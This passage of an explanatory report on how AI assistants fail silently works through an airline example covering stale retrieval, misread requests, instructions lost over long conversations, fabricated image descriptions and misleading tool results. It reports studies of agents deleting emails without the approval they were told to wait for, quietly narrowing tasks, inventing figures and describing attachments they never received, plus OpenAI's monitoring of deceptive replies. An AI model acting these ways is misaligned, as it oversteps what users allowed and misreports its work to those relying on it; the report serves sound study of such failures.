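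*VersionRAG* (2025) records how a document's versions relate to each other and uses those links to direct the search. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, *VersionRAG* answered 90% of questions correctly on a test about document versions, against 58% for plain RAG. However, some of the questions written for *VersionRAG* name the date of the version they ask about. Customers seldom do that, so a customer-service system would also need to default to the current version.

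Filtering passages just before the model answers has worked less well. Hu and colleagues had a reasoning model judge each page for relevance and reliability and remove the bad ones. When republished and fabricated pages were included and web addresses were visible, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43% to 58% but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 35% to 20%. When outdated pages were the only problem, it didn't help GPT-5.4-mini.

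End-to-end tests with fixed questions can also catch a stale answer, but their reference answers need updating too. Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers in their own test questions and found that 86% of the errors came from changes in the world after the answers were written. If the airline's test set still lists 60 days as the right answer, the assistant will pass the test by giving the outdated answer, then fail it after someone corrects the index.

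For documents the operator controls, the best of these options is probably to remove or mark the old version when the new one arrives, because the later checks all have to work out which version is current. An assistant that searches the web depends on other people to do this. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to look for outdated PDFs and pages from earlier elections that are still live on their sites.

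## Requests that the model misreads without asking

A manager at the airline asks an internal assistant, "What was our refund rate in May? I need it for the cash forecast." The assistant queries the bookings database, finds that 100 of 2,000 bookings were refunded, and replies that the refund rate was 5%. The arithmetic is right and the reading is reasonable, but the manager wanted the share of ticket revenue that was refunded. That figure is much higher because refundable tickets cost more than others.

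| Meaning of "refund rate" | Calculation | Result | Reserve for June, on expected sales of $700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bookings | 100 / 2,000 | 5% | $35,000 |
| Share of sales revenue | $72,000 / $600,000 | 12% | $84,000 |

The manager sets aside $49,000 too little. The model picked one of the phrase's two plausible meanings and didn't mention the other. Since 5% is a believable refund rate, the manager has no reason to suspect that the phrase could be read another way.

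A reviewer can spot the mistake only by comparing the database query, which counts bookings and never adds up any money, with the words "cash forecast" in the request. If the manager had left those words out, nothing in the transcript would show that the assistant had calculated the wrong quantity.

### Five kinds of misreading

Mismatches between request and answer were common in the WildChat conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied. They can arise in at least five ways.

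| Kind | In the airline example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word | "Refund rate" can mean a share of bookings or of revenue | The query, if the request hints at the meaning |
| Missing constraint | An employee asks the assistant to email customers about a delay, and doesn't mention that the legal team must approve such emails | The airline's approval rules |
| Wrong guess about purpose | A customer asks for a receipt and gets a payment confirmation, but needed a tax invoice for an employer | The customer's purpose, which may appear nowhere |
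| Lost instruction | A customer writes "don't book anything until I confirm", and 40 messages later the assistant books | The earlier message |
| Narrowed task | An employee asks for a summary of all 300 complaints from May, and the assistant reads only the 50 with "refund" in the subject line | The tool calls, or the model's reasoning if the operator stores it |

A full transcript can expose a lost instruction or a narrowed task because the user said what they wanted. When a model misreads an unclear request without asking, the missing information may never have been in the conversation. *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding assistants, makes clear requests unclear by omitting the goal, removing a constraint or replacing an exact term with a vague one.

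### How rarely models ask

In linguistics, *grounding* is what people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other, such as asking "which one?" or repeating a request back. (The groundedness checks used on retrieved answers are unrelated.) *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Stanford, used a language model to label such moves in logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat and, for comparison, in conversations where a person played the assistant.

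In the chatbot logs, 18% of user turns corrected a misunderstanding, compared with 3% when the assistant was a person, though the tasks differed between the datasets. The chatbots and the human assistants each asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, even though the chatbots had more misunderstandings to prevent. The chatbots' users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns. The chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, perhaps covering several readings of the request at once.

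Shaikh and colleagues built a test from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat, some of which needed a clarifying or follow-up question. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly handled 96% of the messages that needed no question, but asked a suitable question for only about 2% of the rest.

Models may fail to ask for clarification because they don't notice the ambiguity, or because they notice it and answer anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these explanations by testing ten older models on 1,000 trivia-style questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One question was when a television series started in 2018, and the answer depends on the country. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the same models had to answer the questions, the ones that asked for clarification most often did so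 for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous.

The models asked for clarification even less often when they were given retrieved passages. A passage that answers one reading of a question may make the question seem unambiguous. This effect matters for any assistant that searches a company's documents before it replies.

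Newer models ask for clarification more often, but mainly when a request leaves out a lot of detail. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They took detailed questions from three test sets and removed the scope, the technical terms, the user's preferences, or all three. With all three removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of runs, depending on the test set. With only one removed, it asked in at most 10% of runs.

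When all the details were missing, GPT-5.4's coverage of what the original question asked for fell by 26% to 65%, but the share of its citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. One full question asked about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, another agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, an error that checking its sources would not have revealed. Its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

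### When a constraint is missing

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared what happens when different parts of a request are missing. They wrote full and incomplete versions of 48 computer tasks and ran them with five recent models in four agent programs, a total of 20,160 runs. Automatic checks recorded whether the agent finished the task and whether it followed the user's constraints, such as which files it was allowed to open.

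| What the request left out | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Users will notice when an agent doesn't know the goal, because it usually leaves the work unfinished. Missing constraints are harder to notice, because the agent finishes as often as it does when it knows them, and the result looks like a success. The zero is harsh, because the checks enforced rules that the agents had never received, and the researchers had deliberately supplied tools that broke those rules. Still, it shows that a finished task is little evidence that the agent did nothing the user would have forbidden.

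Huang and colleagues also estimated the effect of giving the full instructions to every agent that asked a question. Success would rise by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about constraints. The researchers advise users to state permitted actions and data access first.

### Instructions lost over many turns

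People often explain what they want in stages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give 60 / 20 = 3 hours. Since 8 melt each hour, the right answer is 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours.

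Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models did about 95% as well as with the original wording, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. When the pieces came separately, the models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, give a full answer too early, and then build on that answer even after new facts contradicted it.

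Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same conversation more than doubled. An operator who tests a conversation once and gets a good answer therefore learns little about whether the next user who has that conversation will get one too.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to models misinterpreting what users write, rather than to a lack of ability. The drop shrinks when a second model rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. But one of Laban and colleagues' results suggests that misinterpretation is only part of the explanation. When the simulated user restated everything in a last message, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it got the full instruction at the start. The last message made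 the request explicit, so the earlier wrong attempts were probably still influencing the answer.

Newer models have the same weakness. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulated users who also changed details and switched tasks. After six such changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics and from 86% to 80% on software repairs.

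In very long conversations, a model can also lose track of an instruction. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can take in, many systems replace the earlier messages with a summary, a step called *compaction*. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an email agent to suggest deletions and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

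In their wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Most of these tests were hard cases, with one instruction at the start of a very long and largely unrelated conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept about 81% of users' constraints. But these summaries still dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

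A model can also stop following a prohibition when its context has not been summarized. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that this happens mainly because the rule competes with more and more text for the model's attention. Obeying a prohibition also leaves no examples in the model's own replies for it to follow later, as obeying an instruction to do something would.

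A reviewer can catch an instruction lost in compaction by comparing the agent's actions with the user's earlier messages, but only if the operator stored those messages. If the log contains only the summary that the model worked from, the agent will appear to have followed its instructions.

### Tasks narrowed to something easier

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe agents that consider a design that meets a requirement, then choose one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. One task was to write a function that repairs the faulty fields in a record with new data and preserves the correct ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered a design that did this, then chose one in which new data could overwrite correct fields. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed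 2 of 69 tests.

That line of reasoning is the clearest evidence in the transcript. Wang and Zhang looked for such cases before any code was written. They asked agents to act as advisers to the people who had written the task and to list where the agents planned to depart from it. GPT-5.6 Luna listed at least one relevant departure in 61 of 113 tasks. Its most common reason was that the requirement could mean something else, followed by the belief that some situations would never arise. These counts include cases where the agent was still undecided, so they overstate how often it would have narrowed the task.

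After the agents reconsidered their lists, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rose from 44% to 50%. When the researchers left out the adviser role and asked directly about departures from the instructions, the model did no better than with no prompt. An operator who asks an agent whether it followed the instructions may therefore get a sincere-sounding yes even when it did not.

### Asking a question or stating the assumption

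Clarifying questions can help a great deal. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 software projects from real freelance jobs, each starting with an incomplete request. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of them without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. Most products would probably see smaller gains, because the researchers instructed the model to ask and a simulated client always replied with checked answers. Models can also misunderstand the reply. When the researchers asked nine models about initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, the models got 3–6% of them wrong.

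Each question also takes the user's time, and some users will give up. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that coding agents' results often levelled off or got worse as the agents asked more questions. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) recommends asking only when the answer would meaningfully change the decision. A simple version of this rule is to ask when

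p × L > c

where p is the chance that the likeliest reading is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and c is the cost of the question to the user. If a customer has two Friday flights and reversing a mistaken change costs $90, a guess has an expected cost of 0.5 × $90 = $45, far more than a few seconds of typing. The difficulty is estimating p, since a model that hasn't noticed the second flight will put it near zero.

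The easier remedy is to answer and state the assumption. If the assistant had written "5% of bookings (100 of 2,000)", the manager might have noticed the problem, and a reviewer certainly could have. But this works only if the user reads the statement and understands what it implies, and models often bury such statements in long replies. Stating the assumption also comes too late if the agent has already sent the email or changed the flight.

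Wen and colleagues found that runs with a stated assumption usually lost more quality than runs in which the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. Agents probably notice the worst gaps most easily, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. It does suggest that stated assumptions are often wrong and that the user still has to correct them.

### Inferring what the user meant

Reviewers who read the refund conversation may disagree about whether it failed. A reviewer from finance would probably expect a share of revenue, and one from customer service a share of bookings. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) makes the general point that two annotators labelling text can bring different assumptions to the same words and both reach reasonable judgements.

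Studies of emotion give some idea of how much outsiders miss. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer-service conversations labelled their own emotions, then other people labelled the same messages. Agreement was only about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that language models, like human readers, failed to identify what writers said they felt. Intentions are probably easier to infer, since people usually write to a chatbot to say what they want, but the reader still has only the text.

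The other detection methods have the same gap. An LLM judge may choose the same likely reading as the model it is checking. A user who doesn't know the request could be read another way won't report a problem. Checking the outcome doesn't help either, because the database does contain 100 refunds among 2,000 bookings.

Sometimes the only evidence that a model misread a request is a later, clearer version of it. Wen and colleagues collected 203 pairs of first and final questions from three junior researchers who had reworded a question after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 pairs, the final question contained information that the first had left out. But Wen and colleagues had asked these researchers to check every answer carefully and try again if it fell short. The airline's manager, who has no such instructions, may not notice the problem with the answer until July, then open a new conversation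 and ask what share of May's revenue went on refunds. The first conversation will still look like a success unless someone connects it to the second.

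## Invented facts, sources and readings of documents

A customer writes to the airline's assistant, "My suitcase arrived with a broken wheel. I've attached a photo. How much will you pay, and how long do I have to claim?" The upload fails without a warning, so the model receives only the text. Its reply makes five claims:

1. The photo shows that the left rear wheel has snapped off.
2. The customer must report the damage within 7 days of receiving the bag.
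3. The airline pays up to $150 for repairs under section 4.2 of its baggage policy.
4. An international treaty limits what airlines owe for damaged bags.
5. Most repair shops replace a wheel within two days.

The model invented the first claim, but it seems fine to the customer, who believes the photo went through and knows that a wheel is broken. Fabrications come in three kinds, and each leaves a different trace in the transcript.

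| Kind of fabrication | Possible case in the reply | Trace in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The two-day repair time, if the model made it up | Usually none, for or against |
| Source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | Section 4.2, if it covers something else | The retrieved text, if the model searched; otherwise only a citation to look up |
| Account of a file, image or page that the model never received | The photo | No such item in the model's input |

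### Why a model guesses

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Those documents contain many birthdays, so the model learns to answer a question about a birthday with a date. But it can't work out the birthday of someone the documents rarely mention from patterns in the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

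Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make such errors even if its training text contains none. The proof uses the model as a classifier. Take a mix of statements, half valid and half wrong, and count each one as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The errors of this classifier set a minimum for the errors in the text the model generates:

error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ

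V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the classifier accepts and the total probability the training text gives them. It is normally small after pretraining. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier misjudges 20% of birthday statements, the model will give a wrong date at least 0.40 − 2/364 ≈ 39% of the time, ignoring δ.

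For facts with no pattern, a simpler estimate of the error rate is the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models can avoid hallucinating, which some researchers have concluded is impossible. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to any question those can't answer, and so never invent anything. Their theorem applies to models whose probabilities match their training text, and later training can change those probabilities.

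### Tests that reward a guess

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests of models discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model tuned to score well should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains invented facts.

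They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the scores are:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
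|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 (the paper prints 2, a slip) | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

A penalty can reverse the ranking of real models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for two small models without web access on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row applies the one-point penalty to those results.

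| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Average score, usual scoring | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Average score, one-point penalty | −0.51 | −0.04 |

o4-mini is slightly better by the usual scoring, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Both models might have answered differently if they had known about a penalty.

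### How much the theory explains

Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring, but they don't measure how much of the guessing in real models results from that scoring. To find out, a lab would have to retrain the same model with different scoring. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5. It gave the model tasks with missing content or broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. GPT-5 made far fewer false claims in such situations than its predecessor, o3. This fits the theory, but the two models also differed in other ways.

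The theory also simplifies what counts as an error. It treats a biography with one false detail the same as one with ten, and it leaves out questions whose meaning depends on something the user didn't say. An earlier version, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, didn't define truth separately from the training text. *Innovation* (2026) explains that under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper defines errors as falsehoods, but its proof assumes error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues expect the mistakes in real training text to make error rates higher.

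Search tools reduce fabrication but don't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores at least as well as "I don't know" on most tests.

### Questions about missing images

OpenAI tested models in the suitcase customer's situation by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, 87% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's.

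Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, reports how often the thinking versions of two models tried to answer:

| Instructions about the form of the answer | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

The two documents describe the measure differently, one as deceptive responses and the other as attempted answers, so the rise from 9% to 34% may partly reflect that difference. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is more reliable. OpenAI attributes part of it to GPT-5.2 prioritising the required format over reporting that it had no image. If the airline uses a model to fill in a form from damage photos, the form should therefore include a "no photo received" option. That would not solve the whole problem, since GPT-5.2 also answered more than half the time under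 lenient instructions.

In a more recent test, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models received tasks that would normally require a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic tests for what it calls input hallucinations, which hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises as inventing the content of missing inputs or claiming to have tools that nobody provided. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 4.7 was honest on 91.8% of prompts that referred to missing context. Users have also reported Claude Opus 4.8 inventing tool results after part of a batch of calls was cancelled (yurukusa, 2026).

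A reviewer can't identify these inventions by their style. *MIRAGE* (2026) found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of images they had received and their descriptions of images they had not. A correct answer is also weak evidence that a model received the image, because models can often infer the answer from the question's wording and their knowledge of the subject. Merely mentioning the test set's name made the models significantly more accurate.

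Even if the photo arrives, the model may describe what broken suitcases usually look like instead of what is in the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) checks for this by comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. The airline could do the same by rerunning a stored conversation without the photo. If the model still reports a snapped left rear wheel, it may not have relied on the photo the first time. This is only indirect evidence, because a model could read the image correctly in one run and guess the same answer in the other.

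### News answers checked by journalists

Public broadcasters have run two large studies of whether AI assistants report the news accurately and support their claims with sources. The BBC published the first in February 2025. According to DW, the German international broadcaster, more than half of the answers had significant issues. Almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors.

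The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a second round with the BBC and published it in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Twenty-two organisations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. Journalists reviewed the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. ASIS's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that there were more than 3,000 answers and that the criteria included accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

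At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the AI-generated answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy errors in 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

The rate of significant issues fell from more than half to 45% in eight months, but the second round added countries and languages, so the assistants may have improved by more or less than that drop. Neither round gives a rate of fabrication. The accuracy errors include outdated information as well as invented details, and the sourcing problems include answers that give no source.

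These figures are also old, and the assistants they describe have since moved to newer models. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was interested in repeating the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 results.

### Error rates in newer models

Factual errors have become less common since then, at least in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on the August update to ChatGPT, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced, GPT-5.5 Instant. An LLM judge with web access looked for factual errors in answers to fact-heavy questions, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower on all three sets. On the user-flagged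 conversations, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI chose these prompts because they were difficult, and it warns that the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. The user-flagged set contains only conversations in which somebody noticed a mistake, which also limits its use for studying silent failures.

The rate also depends on whether the judge counts claims or whole responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The reason is that GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. Suppose a model makes 10 independent claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is

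1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18.3%

If the next model lowers the error rate per claim to 1.5% but makes 13 claims, the chance that at least one is wrong is still 1 − 0.985¹³ ≈ 17.8%, so a customer who acts on the whole answer is hardly better off.

OpenAI has also estimated how often its models deceive users in ordinary traffic. It used automated monitors to check the reasoning of GPT-5.2 Thinking in a large sample of conversations from before the model's release. The monitors classified 1.6% as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The category includes invented facts and citations, false claims about tools, and answers more confident than the model's reasoning. It leaves out many ordinary errors, because OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. An invented repair time, for example, doesn't count if it also appears in the model's reasoning.

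For GPT-5.5, similar monitoring suggested an increase in fabricated facts. OpenAI suspects that some of these were false alarms caused by removing identifying details from the conversations. For example, if the software deletes a name from the customer's message, the monitor may treat the same name in the reply as invented.

Outside tests from August 2026 mostly measure whether chatbots repeat falsehoods that other people invented. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation,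 in some cases after Full Fact had published a fact check.

### Checking the suitcase reply against its transcript

To check the reply about the suitcase, a reviewer can work through the transcript in three steps:

1. List everything the model received, including system instructions, messages, attachments and tool results.
2. Do a groundedness check by hand, claim by claim, and read each supporting passage instead of only confirming that it exists.
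3. Look up the remaining claims elsewhere, starting with those the customer is most likely to act on.

The customer's message has no attachment. The model made two tool calls. The first looked up the booking and returned the flight number and arrival date, and the second searched the baggage policy and returned sections 4.1 and 4.2. Section 4.1 requires customers to report damage within 7 days of receiving the bag. Section 4.2 offers up to $150 for essentials when a bag arrives late.

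| Claim in the reply | Evidence in the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The photo shows a snapped left rear wheel | No image in the input | Fabricated |
| The deadline is 7 days | Section 4.1 gives the same deadline | Supported |
| Section 4.2 pays up to $150 for repairs | Section 4.2 covers late bags, not repairs | The source does not support the claim |
| A treaty limits what airlines owe | None | Unresolved |
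| Most shops replace a wheel within two days | None | Unresolved |

The $150 claim is the easiest to miss because section 4.2 is real and contains that amount. A reviewer who only checks that the section exists will accept the claim, and an automatic check for matching words and numbers might too.

Reviewers can easily check the photo claim only if the transcript records attachments. Some operators store only the text of a conversation, perhaps to save space or protect privacy. Their reviewers would see a customer mention a photo and the model describe one, with no sign that the upload failed. Recording each attachment's type and size would be enough to expose the problem, even if the operator deletes the image.

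### Claims from the model's memory

Neither the treaty nor the repair time appears in the transcript, so the model must have produced both from what it learned in training. The treaty claim is true, since the Montreal Convention of 1999 sets such limits for most international flights. The repair time may be a guess. A reviewer can't tell them apart from the transcript alone, because it doesn't include the documents the model was trained on. A reviewer who counted every unsupported claim as a fabrication would wrongly include the treaty claim.

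Outside sources can settle some of these claims. In one test for the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in a response, then check them in batches of ten with a web browser and mark each as true, false or unsure. In a separate test on ChatGPT prompts, people independently assessed claims extracted by a grading model and agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

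Another option is to ask the model the same question several times. If it gives a repair time of two days, then a week, then three weeks, it is probably guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 was with Kalai's birthday. Consistent answers are less informative, because a model can repeat a common misconception every time.

The airline could also instruct the assistant to state only what its documents support. If the assistant complied, the reply would no longer include the repair time, but it would also leave out the treaty.

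## Tool and pipeline errors that become normal-looking answers

An assistant that states only what its tools return will still be wrong when a tool's result is wrong. Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant whether Saturday's flight to Lisbon has any premium economy seats left. The model runs the seat search with the cabin set to "premium_economy". The reservation system calls that cabin "premium", so the search finds no match and returns status 200 with an empty list. The assistant replies that the flight has no premium economy seats left, although it has 14.

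The search finished normally, the empty list was in the right format, and the reply agrees with the list, so the reply passes a groundedness check. An empty list can mean the cabin is full or the search used a name the system doesn't have. The model can't distinguish these cases from the list alone, and the customer never sees the list.

### One search, four spellings

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) tested how commercial online services respond to such near-miss requests. One service searches for people by seniority and employer size. It expects "vp" for vice presidents and "51,200" for companies with 51 to 200 employees. All four test calls returned status 200 with no error.

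| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Left out | 160,884 |

The second call makes it look as if companies of this size have no vice presidents. In the third, the hyphen made the service ignore the size filter, so the count is the same as with no filter. An agent that trusted this result would overstate the number of vice presidents at these companies almost sixfold. The third result is also harder to recognize as wrong than the second, because 160,884 is a believable count, unlike zero.

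No single response reveals an ignored filter, so the researchers compared three calls for each parameter:

1. A base call without the parameter.
2. The base call plus a valid value for the parameter.
3. The base call plus an altered version of that value, such as a synonym or a different format.

They compared the number of results and the first five rows.

| Result of the third call | Verdict |
|---|---|
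| An error message | Honest error |
| Same as the second call | The service interpreted the altered value correctly |
| Empty, although the second call was not | Silent empty result |
| Same as the first call | Silent drop: the service ignored the value |
| Anything else | Silent coercion: the service took the value to mean something else |

They made the base call twice to see how much the results varied when nothing in the call changed. One count fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 between the two calls. They also excluded any parameter whose valid value did not change the results, since the test could not detect a dropped filter there. Some of those services may ignore the parameter every time, so the test probably misses some silent failures.

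### Rules in the schema and rules in prose

Services publish a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the parameters they accept. If the schema lists a parameter's permitted values, a *validator* (a program that checks calls against the schema) can reject any other value. Often, though, the schema only requires the value to be text, and the permitted values appear in a sentence written for people.

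Li and colleagues scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. The services interpreted 47 of the altered values correctly. The other 172 differed sharply depending on where the vendor had stated the rule.

| Where the rule appears | Honest error | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| In the schema, where a machine can check it | 111 | 0 |
| Only in prose | 17 | 44 |

The researchers reached all the vendors through one intermediary, Monid, whose validator produced 110 of the 111 honest errors before the calls reached the vendors. The experiment therefore shows little about how the vendors would have handled those calls. It does show that a validator catches violations of the schema's rules and lets other errors through, which is useful to operators who can put a validator in front of their own tools. Monid's error messages also listed the permitted values, so an agent could correct its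 call. The 14 rejections that came from vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

The researchers work for Monid, whose service includes a validator, so a finding that validation prevents silent failures favours their employer. They disclose the affiliation but argue that the findings are unflattering to the vendors rather than favourable to Monid. They have published an identifier for every call so that others can check the results. Their survey of 2,501 public service descriptions, which didn't involve Monid, suggests that the gap is common. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had any rule that a machine could check, and 40.1% of the documents stated at least one rule in prose that was missing from the schema.

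### What the agents told users

Next, the researchers gave twelve models access to a people-search service with a "department" parameter. The parameter's description gives one example, "executive", but the service accepts 18 terms. When asked to find engineers or human resources staff, the models chose reasonable terms that the service doesn't accept, and all 88 scored attempts failed silently. After the researchers added the accepted terms to the schema, none of 89 attempts failed silently.

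They also ran full conversations, in which each model received the real result and then answered the user. The last result was empty in 94 of these, although the true answer was often in the millions. The categories below overlap.

| What the agent did | Share of the 94 conversations |
|---|---|
| Tried a different value before answering | 12% |
| Told the user that no such people exist | 41% |
| Said so without any caveat | 28% |
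| Invented a figure | 12% |

One model replied that nobody works in engineering roles at US companies. Another gave a figure of 5 to 7 million engineers, which must have come from its training because the search had returned nothing.

Li and colleagues report that agents detected the failure 12% of the time, but this figure counts only agents that tried again. One Claude model suggested that the department value might need to be different, then reported zero anyway. Most replies included some caveat, so the 12% probably understates how often agents recognized a possible problem. A caveat does little to help the customer, who has less information about the query than the agent has.

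Changing the query did not help either. One agent searched for "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", and found nobody each time because the accepted term was "it". Another removed the department filter and got 42,619,384 people from every department. If it had reported that number as the count of engineers, the failure would have become a silent drop instead of an empty result.

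These rates come from a service that the researchers chose because its accepted terms were partly hidden. When they repeated the experiment with two other vendors, they got no silent empty results. One of those vendors sells cars, and its documentation describes a car's condition as "used or new". Asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in 23 of 23 attempts and received a plausible list of the wrong cars, although the service would have accepted "cpo". The documentation encouraged this misinterpretation, and the three-call test can't detect it because "used" is a valid value.

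### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

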